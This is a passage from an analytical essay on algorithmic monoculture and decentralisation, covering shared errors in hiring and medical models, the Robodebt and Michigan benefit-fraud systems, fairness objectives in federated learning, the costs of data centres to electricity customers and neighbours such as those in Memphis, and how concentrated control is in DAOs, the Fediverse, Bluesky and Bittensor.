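*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how far errors coincide by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. A result of 1 means the errors coincide as often as they would by chance. If two employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of applicants, by chance both would reject the same 4 per cent. If they reject exactly the same people, the result is 20 divided by 4, or 5.

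They then tested whether sharing training data raises this number. Using German credit records and American census data, they trained some groups of models on the same records and others on different records from the same source. Average accuracy was nearly identical, but the models with shared training data generally failed the same people more often. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

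Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, did not always make errors more alike. In tests on photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on one shared foundation model had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of the small photograph collection.

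Commercial products show the same pattern of shared failure. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined eleven datasets, each classified by three commercial systems. On one set of recordings of spoken digits, Microsoft's system was wrong 21.7 per cent of the time, IBM's 25.9 per cent and Google's 47.2 per cent. If these errors had been independent, all three systems would have been wrong on 2.7 per cent of the recordings. They were all wrong on 12.9 per cent, nearly five times as many.

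Competition between the companies did little to help the people in those recordings. When one system improved between 2020 and 2022, on average only 10 per cent of the cases it corrected were ones that both rivals also got wrong, although these made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected. In one test of how well systems judged whether customer reviews were favourable, Amazon's system corrected 78 such cases but began to get 78 others wrong.

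Toups and colleagues also compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images. The dermatologists' errors coincided even more than the models' did, so replacing one algorithm with several human experts would not have made the errors independent. But the dermatologists' shared errors did not vary significantly with skin tone. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than chance would predict on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. A patient with dark skin would therefore have gained less from a second model's assessment than a patient with light skin.

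### Language models that err alike

Employers now also screen applicants with large language models, which dozens of companies sell. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models to find out how much they really differ. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them, so variety may shrink as models improve.

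They also simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these people were probably unsuited to the job, so the 20 per cent figure does not measure wrongful rejection.

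In a further simulation, firms had a fixed number of jobs, as Hedden and Raghavan recommend, and monoculture compared more favourably. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose between them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. This could help people who have little time or money to spend on job hunting.

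In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the source of the agreement. They gave ten openly available models pairs of invented candidates for jobs that usually require a degree, and varied the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest race, sex and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent.

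Much of this rise reflects better judgement, because the post-trained models gave more weight to qualifications and so agreed more often on which applicants were stronger. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. Of candidates whose graduation dates implied an age of 45 or more, 20.1 per cent were excluded, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who appeared to be 35 or younger. The models tended to favour Black and female applicants slightly, so a shared bias does not always run in the traditional direction. The profiles were short and synthetic, and the largest model had 35 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the systems that employers buy.

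*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real applications screened by 42 models that one vendor, pymetrics, ran for multiple companies. Of people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected by all ten. To keep the chance of universal rejection below 0.1 per cent, an applicant would have needed 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The same researchers reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and found almost exactly the rate of universal rejection that independent decisions would produce. The contrast is the best available sign that algorithms have brought a new kind of exclusion to hiring, although it does not show how many of the rejected applicants were qualified.

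Many more people could be affected, since over 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies used the same résumé-screening service, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). These companies may not share an algorithm, because a vendor can build a different model for each client. But clients have little reason to ask whether their rivals reject the same people, and in most cases none of them can see the others' decisions.

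### Repairing one system

A shared system has the advantage that one correction can reach everybody. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes follow directly from one ranking than when they result from many algorithms and the order in which firms hire.

In the best-known example, American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm's designers had it predict the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that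 removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers took the problem to the manufacturer, and together they found that predicting a combination of health and cost cut the bias by 84 per cent. Changing this one product could therefore help patients in every hospital that used it, although the product had first spread the error to millions of people. Switching supplier might not have helped, because predicting cost was common across the industry. A rule against using cost as a measure of need would correct many separate products as effectively as one.

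### Robodebt and Michigan

Even a system that is easy to repair needs operators who are willing to repair it. Two governments, one national and one regional, automated the search for overpaid benefits and were slow to admit their errors.

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, compared people's reported earnings with their annual tax records. It divided a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights and treated any difference from what a claimant had reported as a sign of overpayment. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lawfully claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation would show her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and she would have to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

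Michigan's MiDAS system, which looked for fraud in unemployment insurance, also sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, even when they had varied. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

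| | Robodebt | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated period | 2016 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| People affected | About 433,000, or one Australian in 60 | About 40,000, or one resident in 250 |
| Errors | Debts based only on averaged income had no legal basis | 93 per cent of 22,427 automated fraud findings that the state reviewed were wrong |
| How it stopped | The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court | The state ended fully automated findings after claimants sued in a federal court |
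| Later compensation | A$112 million, and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025, besides refunds | $20 million agreed in 2022, besides refunds |

The error rates are not directly comparable. The Australian debts were unlawful because averaged income could not prove them, though some of the people may have owed something. The Michigan figure comes from a review of individual findings.

Regional control limited the damage in Michigan, since the system could not accuse anyone in another state's scheme. But each claimant still faced a single system, because a Michigan worker could not ask Ohio's agency for a second opinion. Separate control also did not ensure different mistakes, as both governments had inferred people's earnings in particular weeks from totals over longer periods.

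The Australian case also weakens the claim that a central system is easier to correct. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned against income averaging before the scheme began, and tribunal members ruled against it from 2017. The department did not appeal these rulings or change its method. National scale did help once the government gave way, because one class action could cover claimants throughout the country. In both places, the effective check was a court independent of the agency running the system. A single algorithm can therefore be a reasonable choice if outsiders can inspect it and force a change, but is dangerous otherwise.

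### Local data and the average patient

Federated learning trains a shared model while the records stay with their holders. Its usual objective includes no special provision for small participants, so it may not protect smaller or poorer communities better than pooling everyone's data does.

In the standard method, federated averaging, the participants look for the model *w* that minimises

*F*(*w*) = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *n*) × *F*ₖ(*w*)

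Here *F*ₖ(*w*) is the model's average loss, a measure of its error, on the records of holder *k*. That holder has *n*ₖ of the *n* records, and the sum runs over all holders. Multiplying *F*ₖ(*w*) by *n*ₖ gives the holder's total loss, so the whole expression equals the total loss on all records divided by *n*. A company that had gathered every record in one place would minimise the same quantity.

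Suppose two hospitals hold 90 and 10 per cent of the records and must choose between two models. For simplicity, the loss is the error rate.

| Model | Error at the large hospital | Error at the small hospital | Weighted average | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| B | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 12% |

Model A scores better under both federated averaging and pooled training. If the small hospital serves a poor district, its patients face five times the error rate of everyone else, even though their records never left the hospital.

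A minimax objective instead selects the model whose highest loss at any hospital is lowest, which is model B. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) proposed an objective of this kind in *Agnostic Federated Learning*. It resembles Rawls's difference principle, because both rank options by how well the worst-off do.

If the hospitals have 9,000 and 1,000 patients, choosing model B over model A raises the number of people misjudged from 700 to 840. The small hospital has 130 fewer errors and the large one 270 more. The large hospital may also refuse to take part if it could reach a 5 per cent error rate by training its own model. A hospital with badly labelled records could have the highest loss under every model, and so determine which model is chosen for everyone.

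*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2020) offers a compromise that raises each holder's loss to a power before averaging, so large losses count for more. Averaging the squared error rates in the example gives 85 for model A and 72 for model B, which is enough to favour B. A higher power brings the result closer to minimax.

Li and colleagues also compared the objectives on the task of predicting from census records whether a person's income was high. They split the records into people with doctorates, who were a small minority, and everyone else. The ordinary objective gave 69.9 per cent accuracy for people with doctorates and 83.3 per cent for the others. The minimax objective raised accuracy to 73.0 per cent for people with doctorates and lowered it to 82.6 per cent for the others. The gain was larger than the loss, but people with doctorates are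 hardly the least advantaged members of society. Minimax training helps whichever group the model predicts least accurately, whereas Rawls's principle concerns those with the fewest resources and opportunities, who may not be the same people.

Federated training can also do worse than pooling. In practice each holder adjusts the model many times between exchanges, so the final model can differ from the one that pooled training would produce. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, trained models on real census data divided among many holders. A few participants whose data was strongly biased against under-represented groups passed that bias on to all the others through their updates. The shared model was more biased than one trained on the pooled records. Because each holder kept its own records, the other participants could not inspect them to find the cause.

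## Who pays for large data centres?

Algorithmic systems also burden people they never assess. Large models need land, electricity and cooling water, and people who live near the data centres or share a power grid with them bear some of the expense and pollution. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts data centres' share of American electricity at about 4.5 per cent in 2024, but the centres are concentrated in certain places. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that in at least four states the largest centres alone take 10 per cent or more of the electricity sold. Some supporters of decentralisation argue that spreading computing across many small sites would distribute these burdens more fairly.

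### How a data centre changes other people's bills

Electricity customers pay for fixed assets, such as power stations and lines, and for the power itself. A new data centre can raise both costs:

1. The company asks a utility for a connection. If the network cannot carry the extra load, the utility builds lines and substations, and somebody has to build power plants.
2. The utility asks a regulator for permission to recover its spending from customers, with a profit, over several decades. The regulator divides the total among classes of customer, such as households and factories, often by how much each class uses or how much it draws at the busiest times.
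3. The extra demand raises the wholesale price. Grid operators turn to the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need generally sets the price for all of them.
4. Some grid operators also pay plant owners to be available in future years. Forecasts of data-centre demand can push up these payments before the data centres open.

The same demand can also lower bills by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Suppose, with invented figures, that a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, buys power at $50 a megawatt-hour and sells 1 million megawatt-hours. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, roughly the American average, pays $1,500. A data centre then adds 500,000 megawatt-hours of demand.

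| Situation | Fixed cost per megawatt-hour for other customers | Wholesale price | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $100 | $50 | $1,500 |
| The network has room, and the utility spends only $20 million a year more | $80 | $50 | $1,300 |
| The utility spends $80 million a year more, which all customers share | $120 | $60 | $1,800 |
| The data centre alone pays the extra $80 million | $100 | $60 | $1,600 |
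| The data centre closes, and the other customers pay for what the utility built | $180 | $50 | $2,300 |

Making the data centre pay for everything built on its behalf removes most of the increase, but households still pay the higher wholesale price.

### The Cornell estimate

In November 2026 Cheng Feng and Fengqi You, of Cornell University, published a study in *Nature Energy* of the grid costs caused by data centres. It covered four large American grids from 2020 to 2025 and used records of roughly 4,000 running and planned data centres. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), which draws on the university's announcement and a CBS News report, states that the growth of data centres led to $8.25 billion of grid costs in 2025, of which the data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38 per cent. The other $5.13 billion fell largely on residents. Lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate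 share of the costs, according to the CBS report, *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*.

Feng and You partly blame the rules that divide costs. Many of these rules rely on past consumption, which a planned data centre does not have. Costs also cross state borders, so residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help to pay for grid upgrades that serve data centres in Virginia.

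The 38 per cent figure is about who paid for grid projects, not how much any household's bill rose. It also depends on which projects are attributed to data centres, and a new line may serve other customers too. The finding about poorer households is easier to accept, since even an equal increase takes a larger share of their income. An extra $10 a month is 0.6 per cent of an income of $20,000 and less than 0.1 per cent of an income of $150,000. Low-income American households already spend about 6 per cent of their income on energy, according to pv magazine's *With load growth and fear of rising utility bills* (2024).

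### Estimates of smaller effects

Watten and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about household prices. Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. The researchers therefore used the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947, after allowing for population and economic output. They treat this as influencing where data centres went without itself affecting electricity prices. They estimate that a 10 per cent increase in data-centre capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4 per cent. Between 2019 and 2024 this would have cut the average customer's rates by 6 per cent.

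Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Highway plans were also a fairly weak predictor of data-centre growth, though the researchers used a test designed for that problem. A bigger limitation is that their data ends in 2024. Residential prices had roughly kept pace with inflation since 2019, but rose 6 per cent in 2025, more than twice the inflation rate, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity affordability and load growth*. Watten and colleagues warn that future limits on supply could reverse their result.

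Other researchers find small increases. A working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania (described in Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, 2026) estimates that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 a megawatt-hour, or about $17 a year for the household in the example, and industrial prices by $5.40. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports a higher estimate, about $38 a year at July 2026 prices. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared postcodes in the state that gained a data centre with others that had similar bills beforehand. The difference was about $0.90 a month and could have been due to chance.

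A study at the University of Southern California also found a rise of less than $1 a month when a utility's data-centre capacity doubled. Bot Mutiny notes that the effect appeared mainly at electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities. This counts against the expectation that local ownership protects customers, though a small utility may have fewer other customers to share the cost.

The largest estimates come from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, including northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres. According to NPR's *AI data centers* (2026), PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres had cost the region's 67 million ratepayers about $29 billion over roughly two years. That averages about $430 per ratepayer, although businesses pay part of it.

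These results conflict less than they seem to, because some researchers measure grid spending, others wholesale prices and others retail bills, in different places and years. NPR's account explains why nobody can give a single national figure. Wholesale increases reach households only when supply contracts and regulators allow it, and engineers can disagree about how much a new substation benefits other customers. Confidentiality agreements also hide what particular data centres pay. Concern about secret discounts is not new. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that Duke Energy planned to charge its other customers $325 million to recover a large customer's discount.

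Future increases may be larger. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled the effect of 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas, with 38.9 gigawatts of demand by 2030. If companies build all of them, which they may not, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices account for 68 per cent of the rise and charges for new transmission lines for the rest.

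Letting companies build gas plants beside their data centres reduced the increase to 0.92 cents, but it would also bring the plants' exhaust closer to people living near the data centres.

### The turbines in south-west Memphis

In June 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would build a supercomputer, Colossus, in a disused factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. Nearby neighbourhoods include Boxtown, a mostly Black community founded by formerly enslaved people after the Civil War. Residents already lived near an oil refinery, a steelworks and a gas-fired power station.

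The local grid could not supply enough electricity quickly, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit group that represents opponents of the project, photographed 35 of them from the air. It calculated that they could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, probably more than any other industrial site in the city. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The turbines also release formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

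The calculation covered the turbines' potential emissions, and xAI may not have run them all continuously. Air tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured. Opponents objected that the tests did not measure ozone, the main component of smog.

The turbines had no air permits. The county health department said portable turbines could run for up to 364 days without them. In June 2025 the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI under the federal Clean Air Act. In July the department granted a permit for 15 turbines, limiting their nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year, less than a tenth of the lower estimate for the 35. Opponents appealed. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that such turbines need permits even for temporary use. By then xAI had installed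 more turbines a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where the NAACP began another legal challenge.

Memphis expected more than $10 million in property tax from the project in its first year, and the city council reserved a quarter of the city's share for neighbourhoods within five miles. The company also promised several hundred jobs and a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling. The people who breathed the exhaust may therefore receive some of the benefits. But residents had no vote on the project, and some council members said they had learned of it only when it became public.

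Researchers disagree about how typical Memphis is. Gore (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Cost to Black Communities*, reports research showing that majority-Black neighbourhoods are twice as likely to host data centres. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber find that data centres are not systematically located in poorer or less white areas, and expect future disputes to concentrate in thinly populated places. The size of the areas compared may matter, because a mostly white county can have a mostly Black neighbourhood beside its data centre. Memphis is good evidence of what can happen to a neighbourhood with little power, but it does not establish that companies usually choose such places.

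### Water

Data centres often use water for cooling, and a litre matters more in a desert than in a rainy region. Farid, Towkee and Nasreen (2026) tried to account for this when they compared nine campuses in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*. They ran small language models that looked for health misinformation, estimated the electricity each request used, and assumed 1.8 litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour. They then multiplied the water by a weight that rose from 1 in places with no water stress to 11 in the most stressed. The results ranged from 0.098 to 1.155 millilitre-equivalents per request, a nearly twelvefold difference.

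Almost all of this difference comes from the weighting. Dividing 1.155 by the maximum weight of 11 gives 0.105 millilitres, hardly more than the lowest figure. The researchers chose how steeply the weight rises with water stress, and a slope half as steep would have produced about a sixfold gap. They also simulated the nine campuses by replaying stored runs rather than measuring water at real sites. They cite an earlier estimate of 10 to 50 millilitres for a medium-length chatbot answer, far more than their small models needed.

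The comparison shows why location matters, but it does not measure what AI uses in practice. Farid and colleagues also cite broader evidence that the American West and Southwest have about 20 per cent of the country's servers but account for around 70 per cent of the industry's water footprint when it is weighted by scarcity. A single company could reduce this harm by sending requests to wetter places, without giving up any control.

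### Tariffs, agreements and moratoria

Utilities and regulators have begun to write special tariffs for very large customers. These typically require long contracts and make the customer responsible for the infrastructure built to serve it (World Economic Forum, 2025). In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio under which new data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The tariff protects other customers from paying for lines that nobody needs. After it was approved, requests for connection fell from about 30 to 13 gigawatts, which suggests that many had been speculative.

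Dominion Energy, the utility serving the most American data centres, has acknowledged that tariffs cannot eliminate the risk of a customer leaving before it has paid for the infrastructure built for it. Tariffs also do little about wholesale prices, which cause about two-thirds of the increase in the Texas model. In *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, Kury (2026) adds that thinly staffed local utilities may struggle to negotiate with the technology companies.

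National measures have been weaker so far. Seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers in March 2026. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require state utilities to consider making large customers pay the costs they cause. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, objected that the bill's protections were voluntary. In Britain the energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed a commitment fee of 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of a project's cost, according to LSE. Even strong rules would probably work slowly. Penn State expects "fair share" rules in the PJM region to limit future increases rather than cut bills at once.

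In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises money, jobs or limits on noise and water use in return for local support. These agreements can cover harms that an electricity tariff does not, and the Memphis tax fund has a similar purpose. But residents can bargain well only if they know what the developer is planning and what the site is worth to it. University of Mary Washington research cited by NPR found confidentiality agreements in 80 per cent of the Virginia localities with existing, approved or proposed data centres.

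Other places have temporarily stopped new projects. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after residents opposed a project near their drinking-water wells and the developer withdrew. A refusal does not always end a project. Tucson's council rejected a large data centre the same month, but the developer continued to pursue the site outside the city's control. Moratoria can also give officials time to write better rules. Norway's grid operator, Statnett, paused new reservations of electricity for data centres in November 2026 while it prepares new rules.

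### Would many small sites be fairer?

The Texas model helps test the case for dispersal. Zhou and colleagues added the same 5 gigawatts of demand at each of six places in turn. With no new infrastructure, the summer electricity shortfall was between 25 and 140 gigawatt-hours at four of them, including Houston and Austin, but 18,700 gigawatt-hours at Childress, where transmission lines are weak. Putting data centres where the grid has room could therefore avoid a lot of construction.

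Choosing better sites did much less to protect people from higher wholesale prices. Once the grid had expanded efficiently, average prices across Texas rose by $4.10 to $4.60 a megawatt-hour wherever the demand was. Fortune (2026) reports a projection that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise wholesale electricity costs nationally by 6 to 29 per cent by 2030. One of the researchers behind the projection, quoted in *Study suggests data centers will boost power bills up to 57%* (plawiuk, 2026), says that spreading the centres out would spare Virginia the worst increases, but that prices would still rise for everyone.

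Many small sites might also need more electricity in total than a few large ones. Farid and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's computing workload grew by about 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018 while data centres' electricity use rose by only 6 per cent, partly because work moved from small server rooms into very large centres. If small sites used a fifth more electricity for the same work, replacing a 1,000-megawatt campus with them would take 1,200 megawatts. The additional power plants would pollute somewhere, and Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that the industry's total environmental footprint depends on how much it builds and very little on where it builds.

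Small data centres can also be unfairly located. A company could replace the campus with fifty 20-megawatt sites, each too small for AEP Ohio's tariff, and put them all where land is cheap and residents have no lawyers. One company could own all fifty, as Google owns the data centres in different regions that it uses to train a single model, so dispersing the machines need not change who makes the decisions or receives the profits.

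Small sites are more attractive when they use existing equipment and grid connections. If the ten hospitals ran their disease-detection model on their own servers, they would need little extra power and no new transmission lines. This is a good reason to use small models where they are adequate, but it does not apply to the largest models, which are less efficient to train across scattered sites.

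### A fair share and a fair say

People near a data centre can receive a fair share of its burdens and benefits without having any say over it. If xAI had installed the best pollution controls from the start and paid every household in Boxtown generously, the residents would have had little reason to complain about their share. They could still object that others had decided what to build near their homes.

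People can also have a say in a decision without getting a fair share of its benefits and burdens. A poor county might vote for a polluting data centre because it has no other way to pay for its schools, a choice a wealthier county would never have to make. If every locality had a veto, rich suburbs would use it most effectively, and developers would look for places that needed the money too much to refuse. Iris Marion Young had a similar worry about local autonomy.

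Local votes also exclude many of the people who pay. New Jersey households that help fund transmission lines for Virginia's data centres cannot vote in Virginia, a case of what Fraser calls misframing. A vote across the whole PJM region would include them, but its 67 million people could easily outvote a neighbourhood that did not want turbines. A fairer arrangement would give the whole region authority over electricity charges and transmission lines, and give people living beside a proposed site the right to see the contracts, enforce pollution limits and refuse the project. Developers could still go elsewhere, so the region would also need minimum standards in every county.

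## Do decentralised systems stay decentralised?

A neighbourhood's right to refuse a data centre protects residents only if they are the ones who exercise that right. If few people vote, three landowners who hope to sell may decide the outcome. A few people can likewise take over a cooperative, a network of independent servers or a self-governing region, even when its rules give everyone a share of control. Most of the gains supporters expect from decentralisation would then disappear. Some decentralised systems publish who holds the votes or which servers hold the accounts, so researchers can test how often this happens.

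### Two measures of concentration

The Gini index measures inequality, here on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 rather than 100. It equals the average difference between the holdings of two randomly chosen holders, divided by twice the average holding. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that together hold more than half of the total.

Suppose five organisations control a network, with shares of 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15 per cent. The largest and any one of the others together hold 55 per cent, a majority, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2. The Gini index is the average gap between holdings (8 points) divided by twice the average holding (40 points), which is 0.2. That is about half the figure for American incomes, so the network looks fairly equal even though two organisations can run it.

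| Who holds control | Gini index | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Five organisations with 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15 per cent | 0.20 | 2 |
| The same five, plus 95 members with nothing | 0.96 | 2 |
| Twenty equal holders, plus 1,980 members with nothing | 0.99 | 11 |
| 40,000 members with one vote each | 0 | 20,001 |

The Gini index rises when researchers count more people who hold nothing, even if nobody's power changes. The Nakamoto coefficient is therefore a better guide to how few parties could take control. It can also mislead, because one person may own several accounts and people who always vote together act as one party. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) raises this problem about measures based on ownership alone.

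### Votes that people can buy

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) runs a service built from programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Members vote on changes to the programs and on spending from a common treasury. Usually each of the DAO's digital tokens carries one vote, and anyone can buy more tokens. Holders who do not want to study every proposal can assign their votes to a delegate.

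Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, analysed 54 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) as they stood in October 2026, using records from the voting platform Tally. In the median organisation among the 52 with data on delegates' holdings, the largest delegate held 41.6 per cent of the delegated votes and the ten largest held 97.8 per cent. The median Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of delegates who together hold a majority, was 2. Votes on recent proposals typically represented only 4.3 per cent of all tokens.

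Many organisations set a quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a valid decision. In 24 of the 38 organisations where delegates could reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone. In another 11, the quorum exceeded all the delegated votes combined, so the organisation could not make a valid decision until more holders took part. Madhwal and colleagues stress that they measured what large delegates could do, and found no proof that any had colluded. A large delegate may also represent many people. In ENS, which manages names for blockchain addresses, more than 6,600 accounts chose the same delegate.

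*Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) studied five organisations up to June 2025 and found that delegation, which was meant to help busy people take part, often concentrated power further. In the lending service Compound, 19 addresses held half the tokens, but 13 delegates held half the delegated votes. Tally lists delegates by voting power unless the user changes the order, so the largest are the easiest to find. Nouns, the most equal of the five, had a Gini index of 0.75 for token holdings, while Compound's was above 0.99. Yet nine holders had half the tokens in Nouns, fewer than in Compound, because Nouns has far fewer members.

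Most of the power that tokens confer was never widely spread. Founders typically reserve tokens for contributors and investors, and give users tokens in proportion to what they have invested, according to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025). *Modern Portfolio Theory in the Crypto-Wilderness* (2026) reports that the average Gini index of Ethereum tokens with more than 100 holders stayed between 0.954 and 0.978 from 2020 to 2025.

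Low turnout gives large token holders more power. If holders cast 4.3 per cent of all tokens, someone with 2.2 per cent can outvote everybody else. In July 2024 a trader known as Humpy and several allies won a vote to move 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into a fund their group had built. The vote was roughly 682,000 to 634,000, and about 87 per cent of tokens were not voted. A compulsory delay before the transfer gave opponents time to negotiate, and Humpy withdrew the plan in return for a promised scheme to pay income to token holders.

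### Many servers, few hosts

Federated social networks can spread control across independent servers that exchange posts, with each user holding an account on one of them. The largest such network, the Fediverse, consists mainly of servers that run the free software Mastodon. Xavier (2024), in *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises*, counted 21,146 servers and about a million monthly active users in August 2024. Half of the users were on 20 servers, and 82 per cent of the servers had fewer than five active users each.

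This is still much less concentrated than commercial social media, where Meta's sites alone received 52 per cent of visits in Xavier's data for late 2023. But the Fediverse is small, and e-mail suggests that it could become more concentrated if it grew. Anyone can run an e-mail server, yet Google handles mail for 28.5 per cent of the most popular internet domains and Microsoft for 10.8 per cent. Running a server takes time, and large providers often treat messages from unfamiliar servers as spam, which may lead small operators to give up.

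Bluesky, a social network with almost 48 million accounts, uses a protocol that lets people move their accounts to another host, but few have chosen one. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, 138,076 people joined and only 4,357, about 3 per cent, picked a host independent of the company, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026). The European host Eurosky had 40,302 accounts, fewer than one in a thousand of the network's accounts. Third parties run most of the servers, but many of those servers hold only a handful of accounts. Are We Decentralized Yet, a website that tracks concentration, counts all of the company's servers as one party. On that basis the Nakamoto coefficient for Bluesky accounts is almost certainly 1, meaning that the company alone hosts more than half of them.

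Bluesky's designers wrote in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) that one person could host an account on a cheap home computer, but that most people would probably use a professional host. Convenience explains much of this choice, since newcomers who accept the default do not have to compare providers.

Costs matter more for the parts of the Bluesky network that collect everyone's posts and make them searchable. *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* compares this work to running a web search engine, which anyone may legally do but few can afford. The company has also run the directory that links each account to its host, but has begun transferring it to a Swiss association.

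### Blockchain-based AI networks

Some AI projects run on independently owned machines and pay in tokens. Participants supply data, chips or models, and other participants, called validators, grade these contributions. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists five things a project can decentralise: data, computing, ownership of models, rewards and governance. Some of its writers work for a company that builds such a network. The paper counts a project as decentralised AI if it meets "some or all" of these criteria. A network could therefore qualify because its chips are spread across many countries, even if a few people made all its decisions.

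*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measures concentration in Bittensor, the best-known network, using blockchain records from all 64 of its active subnets, which are separate markets for particular AI tasks. Both rewards and stakes, the tokens participants lock up as a deposit, were heavily concentrated. Rewards depended much more on the size of the stake than on the quality of the work. A validator's grades count in proportion to its stake, so validators with the largest stakes have the most influence over who earns new tokens. Lui and Sun propose capping the influence of the largest stakes, so that more participants would have to collude to gain a majority.

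This evidence comes from one network and can't be generalised to all of them. But any AI network that weights votes by tokens gives early and wealthy holders the same incentive to accumulate power.

### Depending on a concentrated layer beneath

A system can have many independent members who all rent from the same few suppliers. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard that lets AI assistants use outside tools, and anyone can run a server for it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in a sample of 179 server addresses, Cloudflare hosted 85.5 per cent of the servers that responded. A fault or a change of policy at Cloudflare could affect most of these servers at once.

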